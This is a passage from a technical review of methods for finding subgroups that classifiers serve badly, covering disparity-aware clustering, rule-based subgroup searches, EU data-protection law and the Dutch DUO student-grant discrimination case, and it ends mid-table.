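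The 5-point threshold is also too low for clusters of this size. Zhao and Chang based it on the gaps they got by dividing the comments into two groups at random, but the clusters are much smaller than the whole set, so chance gaps in them are larger. If the classifier were equally accurate for both races everywhere, we should still expect three or four of the eight k-means clusters to have gaps above 5 points. The worst k-means cluster contains only 26 comments that mention Black people, and its gap of 22.1 points has a standard error of about 11.

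LOGAN nearly doubled the largest gap for gender, but the make-up of the clusters, which Zhao and Chang give in an appendix, suggests an explanation other than a real advantage for the method.

| | Comments mentioning women | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN's two largest clusters | 1,413 | 85% | 80% |
| LOGAN's other five clusters | 262 | 63% | 80% |

LOGAN put 84% of the comments about women into two clusters where the classifier did well on them, and spread the rest over five clusters where it did badly. Accuracy for men stayed between 78% and 83% in all seven clusters. Every cluster therefore had a gap of at least 5 points, compared with three of the ten k-means clusters. Accuracy for women was at least 74% in every k-means cluster.

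We would expect this pattern if LOGAN had separated the comments about women by whether the classifier got them right. LOGAN may instead have found a real region of difficult comments that k-means split between clusters. The published figures are not enough to decide between these explanations, but another result from the same experiment favours the first. Zhao and Chang also measured the gaps by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. On that measure, the largest gender gap was 0.094 with k-means and 0.092 with LOGAN, so LOGAN had an advantage only on the measure that its clustering rewarded.

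They ran a second experiment on a classifier that recognises objects in photographs, comparing its accuracy for pictures of men and of women. The overall gap was at least 5 points for 14 of 26 objects. K-means found a cluster with such a gap for 19 objects, and LOGAN did for 21. On average, the share of clusters above the threshold was 34.0% with K-means and 35.7% with LOGAN, while the share of images in those clusters fell from 57.7% to 54.9%. Most of the gain over the overall comparison therefore came from clustering itself, and little came from LOGAN's reward.

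### Can a reward for gaps create them?

Suppose a classifier makes its errors at random. With a large enough λ, LOGAN could put the misclassified women and the correctly classified men in one cluster and everyone else in another. Both clusters would show a 100-point gap between women and men, even though the classifier treats them the same. Choosing λ by the number of gaps it produces, as Zhao and Chang did, also makes such artificial gaps more likely.

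Zhao and Chang argue that LOGAN's clusters remain almost as compact as those from k-means. In the race comparison, the sum of squared distances was only 0.2% higher. This rules out the extreme case above, but it is less reassuring than it seems. BERT's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and many comments may lie at nearly the same distance from several centres. Moving those comments between clusters would barely increase the sum, yet in a cluster with 29 comments about Black people, moving three misclassified ones changes the gap by several points. Zhao and Chang do not report the increase for gender, where LOGAN changed the clusters most.

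Disparity-aware clustering can still be useful despite this objection if an auditor tests its clusters on held-out data, assigning each new person to the nearest centre without looking at the errors. A gap that came from sorting individual errors would then disappear. Zhao and Chang did not run this test, so their gender result remains unconfirmed. The plain method needs the same test when it searches many clusters, but its gaps are more credible before testing because it forms the clusters without using the errors.

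### Splitting where errors vary most

Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, or HBAC, uses the errors more sparingly. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, designed it for recommendation systems, which often serve people with mainstream tastes better than others. They clustered users on the embeddings that the recommender had already built, with no information about protected attributes. Holstege and colleagues later adapted the algorithm to categorical data for their audit of Dutch student grants. Each person has a value of some metric, such as 1 if the classifier was wrong about them and 0 if it was right. Their version works like this:

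1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which the metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two with k-means or k-modes.
4. Keep the split if both halves reach the minimum size and at least one half has an average metric as high as the original cluster's. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole.
5. Return to step 2 until the maximum number of iterations.

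Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of 1,000 people, and each cluster must have at least 100 people. The first split gives a cluster of 600 with an error rate of 10% and a cluster of 400 with an error rate of 35%. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.30 and 0.48, so the algorithm splits the 400 next, into 250 people with an error rate of 20% and 150 with 60%. The 150 now have the highest standard deviation, but they are too few to form two clusters of 100, so the algorithm moves on to the other clusters. If it finds none with a higher error rate, the auditor is left with the 150, whose error rate is 60%, compared with 13% for everyone else.

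For a metric that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the error rate and is highest at 50%. HBAC therefore chooses to split the cluster whose error rate is closest to 50%, and clusters with rates of 10% and 90% have equal priority. The condition on the average in step 4 never blocks a split, because a cluster's average is the weighted average of its two parts, so at least one part always matches or exceeds it. Only the minimum size stops the splitting, which makes it the most important setting.

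HBAC compares a cluster with the rest of the population, not two protected groups with each other, so it does not favour clusters where the local disparity is large. An auditor who has data on the protected attribute can still measure that disparity in each cluster afterwards. OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool*, a catalogue entry for software that compares clusters in this way, lists the false negative rate, the false positive rate and accuracy as possible metrics.

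Holstege and colleagues' version of HBAC uses the errors to choose which cluster to split but not where to split it, so it has less freedom than LOGAN to sort individual errors. It still searches for high error rates, and in their simulations it produced substantial differences between clusters even when the metric had the same average everywhere, though these differences disappeared on held-out data.

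The City of Amsterdam tried a version that gives the errors more weight. It adds the error to the clustering features and gives it a larger scale than the others, so that misclassified people lie closer together. The city warns that too large a scale produces clusters of people who have nothing in common except being misclassified. λ controls the same trade-off in LOGAN.

Amsterdam also compared k-means with DBSCAN and MeanShift, two methods that form clusters wherever points are densely packed. K-means found the cluster with the largest excess of errors in three of four datasets. The density-based methods did better on synthetic data in which pockets of errors lay inside larger clusters. However, the size of the excess is a doubtful basis for choosing a method, since a method that creates spurious subgroups would also score well.

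### Clustering on predictions

Several methods from 2026 cluster on the classifier's predictions together with the content of the text or image. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) combines the two because clustering on content alone ignores how the classifier behaves, while clustering on predictions alone groups unrelated texts. It joins each text's embedding to the text's predicted probabilities, which are multiplied by a weight α. It then links each text to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely linked communities in the resulting network. This does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance, although another setting controls how fine they are. *AIA²* repeats the clustering during training because the regions where a classifier fails change as it learns.

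Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, give the most thorough test of the idea. They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and searched for clusters with a Gaussian mixture model. This model treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points and gives every image a probability of belonging to each cloud. It looks for the clusters that maximise

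Σ log Σ P(c) · P(z | c) · P(ŷ | c)^γ

where the outer sum runs over the images and the inner one over the clusters. P(c) is the share of images in cluster c, z is an image's embedding and ŷ is the classifier's prediction for it. When γ is zero, the predictions have no influence, and a higher γ makes the members of a cluster more alike in their predictions. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses a similar model that also includes the true labels, so that errors enter directly. It assigns an image to a cluster only if the probability exceeds a threshold, which leaves doubtful cases out.

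Bissoto and colleagues fitted 15 clusters on one set of about 22,000 images and measured the classifier's performance on another. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, but only from 80% to 95% across subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The wider range across clusters is unlikely to be due to chance, because the clusters were fitted and evaluated on separate images.

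But part of the range follows from clustering on predictions. The worst cluster had a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 98% because it consisted almost entirely of images that the classifier labeled positive. Any such set has hardly any false negatives, and nearly every healthy patient in it is a false positive. The cluster's accuracy of 61% is the share of its patients who had an enlarged heart. Putting so many of the correctly detected cases in one cluster also leaves fewer for the others. The overall false negative rate was 53%, but it was above 75% in several other clusters, including 90% in one that consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. An auditor should not compare these rates with those of subgroups formed without the predictions.

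The method also finds real structure. In a separate test, Bissoto and colleagues added bright lines and hospital tags to some images in a way that misled the classifier. The clusters correctly separated the images that had neither mark, only one of them, or both. In the original data, the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which the standard attributes did not record.

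*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) groups medical images by their embeddings alone, without using predictions, and then treats the clusters as if they were protected groups when training a classifier. None of these four methods looks for a gap between protected groups within a cluster, so LOGAN remains the more relevant method for finding a local disparity.

### Saying who is in a cluster

A cluster is a list of people, and an auditor needs to know what they have in common. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool for this purpose, which runs plain k-means on one-hot features. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, then sorts the clusters by accuracy, false negative rate or another metric and hides those that are too small. Cabrera and colleagues also tried density-based clustering but found it less useful with so many yes-or-no features.

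FairVis describes each cluster by its dominant features, meaning those on which nearly all members share a value. It finds them by calculating the entropy of each feature:

entropy = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the share of the cluster with a given value, and the sum runs over all values. The entropy of sex is zero if everyone in the cluster is male, 0.06 if 99% are, and 0.69 if half are. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, each with its most common value.

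Cabrera and colleagues demonstrate FairVis on Adult, using a neural network that is 85% accurate. One suggested cluster had an accuracy of only 71%, and its dominant features showed that it was mostly married women whose relationship was "wife". The cluster contains few men, so comparing it with the whole population cannot show whether the classifier treats wives worse than husbands. In another demonstration, on data about defendants and reoffending, FairVis suggested a cluster of 249 people, mainly white women charged with felonies. Its false positive rate was 39%, compared with about 29% overall.

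Low entropy can mislead when a value is common throughout the data. If nine in ten people in the dataset were born in the same country, country of birth will look dominant in almost every cluster without distinguishing any of them. FairVis lets the analyst check for this by comparing a cluster's features with those of the whole dataset. Bissoto and colleagues list only attributes that are clearly more or less common in the cluster than outside it, but they could not fully explain several of their clusters. When they replaced the general image embeddings with ones from a medical model, the performance gaps were similar but the descriptions changed. Four of the 15 new clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the old ones.

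Cabrera and colleagues had not yet tested whether FairVis suggests the subgroups that analysts consider important. A description can also fit its cluster loosely. In their demonstration on Adult, "married women" describes most but not all members of one cluster, and many married women are in other clusters. To investigate further, the analyst has to define new subgroups by sex, marital status and relationship. The subgroup on which the classifier is least accurate has only 44 members. Fewer than nine of them are positive cases, which is far too few to estimate a false negative rate.

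## How do rule-based searches find subgroups that can be described in words?

Rule-based searches consider only subgroups that a rule defines, such as "managers under 40". The rule describes the subgroup exactly, and anyone can check whether a new person meets it. An auditor needs to be able to say who belongs to a badly served subgroup in order to collect more data on its members or warn the classifier's users about them. When a description is added to a cluster afterwards, as in FairVis, it fits only some of the members.

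Rules also make it harder to create a disparity by sorting individual errors, as LOGAN can. A rule based on occupation and age cannot separate two people of the same occupation and age, even if the classifier is wrong about only one of them.

The drawback is the number of possible rules. Adult has 14 occupations, and a rule may name any set of them, such as "managers or salespeople", which gives 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 non-empty sets. Combining these with sets of education levels, of which there are 16, gives more than a billion rules. Allowing only one value per attribute leaves fewer rules, but the number still multiplies with each attribute. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, count up to 5.8 billion subgroups of this simpler kind in US census data.

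### Growing a tree towards the disparity

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), in *FairTest*, present a tool of the same name that checks only a small fraction of the possible rules. It needs each person's protected attribute, the classifier's error for that person, and the other attributes that a rule may use. It then grows a tree:

1. Measure how strongly the protected attribute is linked to the error in the current group. For two protected groups, this can be the difference in their error rates. For a numerical attribute such as age, it can be a correlation.
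2. Try dividing the group on each attribute in turn, at a threshold if the attribute is numerical and into one part per value if it is a category.
3. Choose the attribute whose parts have the strongest link on average. Stop if that average is no higher than the link in the undivided group.
4. Repeat the process in each part, up to a maximum depth (five by default), and drop parts with fewer than 100 people.

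FairTest grows a decision tree on one part of the data, and each path down the tree is a rule that describes a subgroup. It then tests these subgroups on another part of the data, correcting for the number of tests. It reports a subgroup only if the link between the protected attribute and the classifier's errors is stronger there than in the larger groups that contain it.

The tree can miss a disparity because it evaluates only one split at a time. Suppose women's false negative rate is 20 points above men's among young managers and older non-managers, and 20 points below it among older managers and young non-managers. If the four groups are the same size and have the same mix of women and men, dividing people by age alone or by occupation alone shows no gap, so FairTest would stop at once. Matilla and colleagues note more generally that a greedy tree like this is not guaranteed to find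 the worst subgroup.

Another problem is that the average in step 3 gives every part the same weight. Splitting Adult by occupation produces 14 parts, so a wide gap among managers would count for only a fourteenth of the average. An auditor can avoid this by using a yes-or-no feature for each occupation.

### Older patients and urgent care

Tramèr and colleagues tried FairTest on a model that uses past insurance claims to predict how often a patient will go to hospital in the next year. The model predicts a number rather than a category, so its error is the distance between the prediction and the true number. The data covered 86,359 people and 128 attributes.

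The average error was 0.42 and rose with age. The link with age was strongest among patients who had previously received urgent care. In that subgroup, the average error was 1.07 for patients aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger ones. The subgroup seems to have had only 91 patients in the test data, so these averages are imprecise, although the link with age was statistically significant.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the number of visits was harder to predict for older people. They trained several versions of the model on random parts of the data and used the spread of the predictions to measure confidence. The link between age and error almost disappeared among patients with high-confidence predictions but remained among those with low-confidence ones. This explains much of the pattern, but if an insurer used the model to set premiums, older patients would still bear more of its mistakes.

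Tramèr and colleagues also tested FairTest on data with known disparities. They gave random yes-or-no outputs to about a million synthetic users, then planted a disparity between high and low earners in ten subgroups defined by location and race. FairTest reliably found strong disparities that affected only a few hundred people. In larger subgroups, it found disparities as small as 52.5% against 47.5%. It reported no disparities other than the planted ones.

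FairTest also compared its tree with a search through randomly chosen combinations of attributes in the Adult dataset. The protected attribute was sex and the outcome was income itself, so this experiment did not measure a classifier's errors among managers. The tree found equally wide gaps after checking an eighth to a quarter as many candidate subgroups as the random search.

### Checking every common combination

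An auditor can also set a minimum share of the data and check every combination of attribute values that reaches it. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) does this with frequent-pattern mining, a standard technique for finding values that often occur together. Each combination includes at most one value per attribute.

The minimum size makes the search fast because adding a condition to a rule can never make the subgroup larger. If too few people are under 25 and have more than three prior offences, the search can skip every longer rule that includes both conditions. The search cannot use error rates in this way, because another condition can raise or lower them. Pastor and colleagues report that their method can process 100,000 combinations in about a dozen seconds.

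For each subgroup S, they calculate the divergence:

Δ(S) = error rate in S − error rate in the whole dataset

They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. A false positive is a defendant whom the tool labels high-risk but who does not reoffend within two years. The overall false positive rate was 9%, and these were the three subgroups with the highest rates:

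| Subgroup | Share of the data | False positive rate above average |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 with more than three prior offences | 2% | 59.4 points |
| Anyone under 25 with more than three prior offences | 2% | 52.7 points |
| Black men under 25 who were held for between a week and three months | 2% | 30.6 points |

The false positive rate in the top subgroup was therefore 68%. The subgroup has more than 100 members, but only those who did not reoffend count towards this rate. Pastor and colleagues give a t-value (the divergence divided by its standard error) of 6.1, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. That would mean only about 23 members did not reoffend. The true rate could easily be 50% or 85%, though either would be far above the average.

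To find out which conditions matter most, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the conditions in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the divergence. For example, suppose being under 25 raises the false positive rate by 10 points on its own, having many prior offences raises it by 20, and both together raise it by 50. Being under 25 adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 20 points. Prior offences contribute the other 30. In the COMPAS subgroup, age and prior offences contributed about equally, and being male contributed little.

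Divergence compares a subgroup with the whole population, so this result does not show that the tool treats young men with many prior offences worse than similar women. That comparison would need the false positive rate for those women. Judging from the t-values, the data include only about five women under 25 with more than three prior offences who did not reoffend, which is far too few to estimate that rate reliably.

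The results can also be repetitive. The three subgroups with the highest false negative rates all consisted of people over 45 charged with misdemeanours, narrowed down by race or number of prior offences. The tool missed every reoffender in all three.

### Searching for a gap between two groups

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They searched the records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals. Using a standard method that compares each subgroup with all patients, they found that patients under 74 without coronary artery or cerebrovascular disease were less likely to die than other patients. But within that subgroup, men and women were about equally likely to die.

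The DiffSub method compares men with women inside each subgroup. It found that men died substantially more often than women among non-Black patients who had diabetes but neither hypertension nor cerebrovascular disease. The standard method would be unlikely to select this subgroup because its overall death rate was not especially high.

DiffSub looks for the rule that maximises

size × gap − λ × dependence

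The size term is high only if the rule covers a good share of both groups. The gap term measures how far apart the two groups' outcomes are. The dependence term measures how much outcomes within the subgroup still vary with people's other features. It penalises subgroups where the gap may arise only because, say, the men are older than the women. λ sets the strength of that penalty.

DiffSub starts with soft thresholds, which let a person partly meet a condition such as "over 45". It gradually sharpens these thresholds while adjusting the rule to improve the score. It doesn't need to list every rule, but it may not find the best one, and each run finds only one subgroup. Xu and Vreeken tested DiffSub on the Adult dataset by comparing the errors of two classifiers. They did not compare a single classifier's errors for two protected groups, although the method could do so.

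### Conditional Bias Scan

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, designed a search specifically for gaps between a protected group and everyone else. Conditional Bias Scan has four steps:

1. Choose the error measure. To study false positives, for example, keep only people who are truly negative and record which of them the classifier labels positive.
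2. Estimate how likely each member of the protected group would be to suffer an error if there were no disparity.
3. Define a score that measures how far a subgroup's actual errors exceed this expectation.
4. Search for the subgroup with the highest score.

For step 2, the scan trains a model on people outside the protected group to predict errors from their other features. It gives more weight to people who resemble members of the protected group. Someone with a 75% chance of membership, based on those features, gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, while someone with a 25% chance gets a weight of one-third. The scan then applies the model to the protected group.

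The score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the errors. One says that the expected rates are right. The other says that the odds of an error are q times as high as expected for everyone in the subgroup. The score of subgroup S is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [ I · ln q − ln(1 − Î + q · Î) ]

where the sum runs over the protected group's members in S, I is 1 for a person who suffers an error and 0 for anyone else, and Î is the expected probability from step 2. When q is 1, the two hypotheses are the same and the sum is zero. A subgroup can score highly because its error rate is far above expectation or because it is large. After the search, a permutation test checks whether chance alone could produce so high a score.

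### Why 14 evaluations are enough

Suppose an auditor is looking for occupations in which a classifier misses too many high-earning women, and the expected false negative rate is 20% in every occupation. The table lists four invented occupations from the highest actual false negative rate to the lowest. The last column gives the score of the subgroup that combines the occupation in that row with all those above it.

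| Occupation | High-earning women | Missed | False negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50 | 20 | 40% | 5.2 |
| Salespeople | 100 | 30 | 30% | 7.3 |
| Clerks | 100 | 22 | 22% | 5.5 |
| Nurses | 50 | 5 | 10% | 2.8 |

The best subgroup is managers and salespeople. The four occupations can form 15 sets, but the auditor needs to score only the four sets in the table.

This works because the score is a sum over people. For any fixed q, each occupation contributes separately to the sum, so the best subgroup contains exactly the occupations whose contribution is positive. When expected rates are equal, a contribution is positive if the occupation's actual rate is above a cut-off. At q = 2, for example, the cut-off is ln(1.2)/ln(2), or about 26%, so the subgroup includes managers and salespeople but not clerks or nurses. Changing q moves the cut-off, but no cut-off would include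 clerks and leave out salespeople. The best subgroup must therefore be the top one, two, three or four occupations in the list.

With 14 occupations, the auditor needs to score 14 sets rather than 16,383. If the expected rates differ, the scan sorts occupations by the highest q at which each still contributes positively, and scoring 14 sets is still enough. Boxer and colleagues also allow a penalty for every value that a rule names, which favours simpler rules. With this penalty, a very low q can also rule out an occupation, so the scan may have to score up to 27 sets.

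Sorting finds the best set of values for only one attribute at a time. When a rule uses several attributes, for example occupation and education, the scan chooses the best occupations, keeps those fixed while it chooses the best education levels, and continues until changing any single attribute no longer improves the score. The resulting rule may not be the best overall, so Boxer and colleagues repeat the search from random starting points, 500 times in their study of COMPAS.

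### Can the scan find a planted disparity?

Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 datasets that combined the attributes of real COMPAS defendants with simulated outcomes and predictions. In each dataset, they chose a protected group at random and either raised the predicted risk or lowered the true risk for one subgroup of it. They measured accuracy as the number of people in both the altered and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the two subgroups each contain 100 people and share 80, the accuracy is 80/120, or 67%.

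Every version of the scan was more accurate than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues developed for their work on fairness gerrymandering, uses linear regression to find people for whom the classifier's errors differ from the overall rate. Both methods came close to the scan's accuracy only when the disparity affected the whole protected group.

The comparison favours the scan in two ways. First, each planted subgroup was defined by a set of values for each of a few attributes, which is exactly the form the scan searches for. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that a real disparity may not follow such neat boundaries. Second, the other two methods are mainly tools for correcting a model and had to be adapted for this test. A scan for false positives can also flag a subgroup merely because its base rate is higher.

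### What does the COMPAS subgroup add?

Boxer and colleagues then scanned the actual COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. Pastor and colleagues' overall false positive rate was much lower, so they must have used a stricter definition of high-risk, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.

ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. With Black defendants as the protected group, the scan found the strongest evidence of a disparity among men. The table shows the false positive rates, and the last row is calculated from the other figures.

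| | Black defendants | Other defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42% | 20% | 22 points |
| Men | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
| Women (estimate) | about 35% | about 23% | about 12 points |

The gap among men is only 3 points wider than the overall gap, partly because Black men make up more than three-quarters of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. An auditor who checked only the overall rates would have reached much the same conclusion.

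The result is more informative about women, for whom the gap seems to be about half as wide. This estimate is rough, because with rounding in the published rates alone, the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. The rates in the table are also not adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as prior offences. The scan's score adjusts for these, but Boxer and colleagues do not report the expected rates used to calculate it.

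A scan with defendants under 25 as the protected group produced a higher score. Among people arrested on felony charges who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a high-risk label to 55% of those under 25, compared with 29% of older defendants.

Boxer and colleagues warn that the scores depend on accurate expected rates, and one of their results suggests that these rates can be badly wrong. With women as the protected group, the scan selected those with at least six prior offences. COMPAS labeled 80% of the 40 who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 65% of men with as many prior offences. The score was 46.9, which seems too high for so few people and such a small gap. Under the formula, each of the 32 women with a false positive can add at most −ln(Î) to the score, and the other eight cannot add anything. The score could reach 46.9 only if the typical expected rate for the 32 women was 23%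 or lower, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% rate among similar men.

### Proving that no other rule scores higher

None of the searches for a gap between protected groups is guaranteed to find the worst subgroup. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for a different measure by using mixed-integer optimisation. The method turns the search into yes-or-no decisions about which conditions to include in the rule. A solver can rule out a whole family of rules once it has shown that none of them can beat the best rule so far. If it finishes, it has proved that its answer is optimal without checking every rule.

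Maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest difference, across all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one set of people and its share of another, such as those a classifier accepts and those it rejects. Matilla and colleagues, whose software searches for the subgroup with the largest difference, illustrate the measure with invented data. In their example, a classifier accepts people of every race and every age band at the same rate but rejects all young people of the "blue" race. This subgroup makes up 11.1% of the rejected people and none of the accepted ones, so the discrepancy is 0.111.

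Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that this search finds the same worst subgroup as a measure that Kearns and colleagues had proposed, the difference between a subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. The version for false positives is

share of all people who are truly negative and in S × |false positive rate in S − overall false positive rate|

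Weighting by size favours large subgroups. Pastor and colleagues' top COMPAS subgroup has a false positive rate 59.4 percentage points above average, but that rate is based on only about 0.4% of defendants, so the subgroup's weighted score would be about 0.002. A subgroup whose truly negative members make up 20% of the population would score 0.010 with a false positive rate only 5 points above average.

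Němeček and colleagues tested the search on Californian census data, with up to 56 million possible subgroups. The solver found the worst rule in each dataset and proved that no rule was worse. They also tried defining subgroups by a weighted sum of attributes, as GerryFair does. The solver could not prove that it had found the worst of these subgroups within the time limit of nearly three hours, but the subgroups it found were consistently more unfair than GerryFair's. An auditor who relied on GerryFair might therefore conclude that a classifier meets a fairness standard when it does not. For this test, however, Němeček and colleagues used the true outcomes instead of a classifier's predictions, so they measured differences in the data, not in error rates.

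The optimum is also only the worst subgroup in the sample, which may not be the worst in the population. Němeček and colleagues give a limit on how far the true discrepancy can exceed the one in the sample. The sample size needed for a given limit grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for many other measures of distance between two sets of people it grows exponentially. But the limit is loose. With 50 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each set, it is 0.29 at 90% confidence, more than twice the discrepancy in the invented example.

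Weighting by size does not solve this problem. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated an unusual subgroup making up 8% of a population and an ordinary one making up 15%. They scored each subgroup by multiplying its measured deviation from the population by its size. When they sampled 30 people from the unusual subgroup and proportionally more from the ordinary one, the ordinary subgroup scored higher more than 20% of the time.

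One recommended approach is to set a minimum subgroup size and then look for the largest deviation. There is also a proof that the best subgroup may combine separate regions, such as "young managers or older nurses". A rule that joins conditions only with "and" cannot describe such a subgroup, so even an exact search over those rules can miss it.

These exact searches have a more basic limitation for an auditor interested in local disparities, because they compare a subgroup with the whole population. In Chen and colleagues' census data, the classifier missed high-earning women managers about as often as it missed high earners in general. An exact search for subgroups with unusual false negative rates would therefore not flag these women, but it might flag the high-earning men in management, whom the classifier missed much less often.

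## What can be found when the protected attribute is not recorded?

Employers and government agencies usually know people's sex and age, but they rarely record ethnicity or religion, so an auditor often can't measure local disparities between ethnic or religious groups. The auditor can still look for subgroups that a classifier treats unusually, and then try to infer which protected groups their members belong to. Holstege and colleagues did this for DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, whose fraud checks had discriminated against students with a migration background.

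### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. An auditor could therefore compare women and men among a company's managers without an exception, but would need one to compare ethnic groups.

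The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, provides such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original version, from 2024, covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that supply them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to the organisations that use these systems (deployers), and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives the present text, which sets six conditions:

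- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
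- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

The newly covered organisations may use the exception only for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The exception does not require them to look for bias. The "strict necessity" standard was disputed during the negotiations, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement restored it.

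Article 9 itself has not changed. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU member states agreed their position on a separate package of data-law changes on 21 October 2026. The package's GDPR changes were still a proposal in mid-November, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described their likely effects on workers.

The exception is more useful to an organisation that audits itself than to an outsider, because it names only providers and deployers, and the fourth condition seems to prevent them from giving the records to an independent auditor. It also can't supply data that nobody collected. The first condition may rule out using individual records whenever group statistics would answer the question, as they largely did at DUO.

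### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a grant for doing so. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a points system to help decide whose address to check:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational level, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on how long they had lived away from home and on discrepancies between official registers. DUO counted a score of 60 or more as high-risk. The table shows the scores for a student aged 21 or 22 with no adjustment.

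| Distance from parents | Lowest vocational | Higher vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |

Distance mattered most. No student who lived more than 20 km from their parents could reach 60, whatever their age or education.

The AI Act's exception would probably not have covered an audit of this system. In its March 2024 response, published by the Dutch lower house of parliament, the government said the system was rule-based and did not learn or use artificial intelligence.

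### How the discrimination came to light

The first evidence came from lawyers. According to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO later hired to investigate, the lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical, but the figure was extreme enough to prompt an inquiry, and DUO stopped using the scores in June 2023.

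The consultancy PwC then compared postcode areas and concluded that DUO had probably checked students in areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than their scores justified. On 1 March 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. In EU law, indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

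Two months later, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided better data. It counted students by their own and their parents' country of birth in 1,401 groups, such as students of a certain age in a certain type of education. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and did not share any individual's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these counts to show that the rule had labeled students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Students have a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

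In October 2024, a court threw out DUO's evidence against one student because the selection process had been discriminatory. Two weeks later, the education minister announced in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024) that the state would reverse all fines and reclaimed grants since 2012, for about 10,000 students. The plan budgeted 61 million euros, with 47 million for the repayments, 14 million for administering them and nothing for damages.

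A second plan covers damages. In the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a later minister accepted that the state was liable and set aside another 80 million euros, about half of it for administration. About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered 500 euros each. Students who were penalised will be offered 2,000 euros plus interest, or can have their losses assessed individually. The repayments began in September 2025 and should end in 2028, while the last damages cases may run until 2030. Both plans will also pay some students who did misuse the grant, because the state can no longer use the evidence against them.

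### Three clusters of students

Holstege and colleagues tested whether clustering could have pointed to the same disparity without data on migration background. They took the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014 and left out 34,050 whom the rule had not scored, for example because DUO did not know where their parents lived. They clustered the other 214,599 by education, age and distance from parents, using their version of HBAC, the algorithm that repeatedly splits a cluster in two. The metric was whether the rule labeled a student high-risk.

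| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
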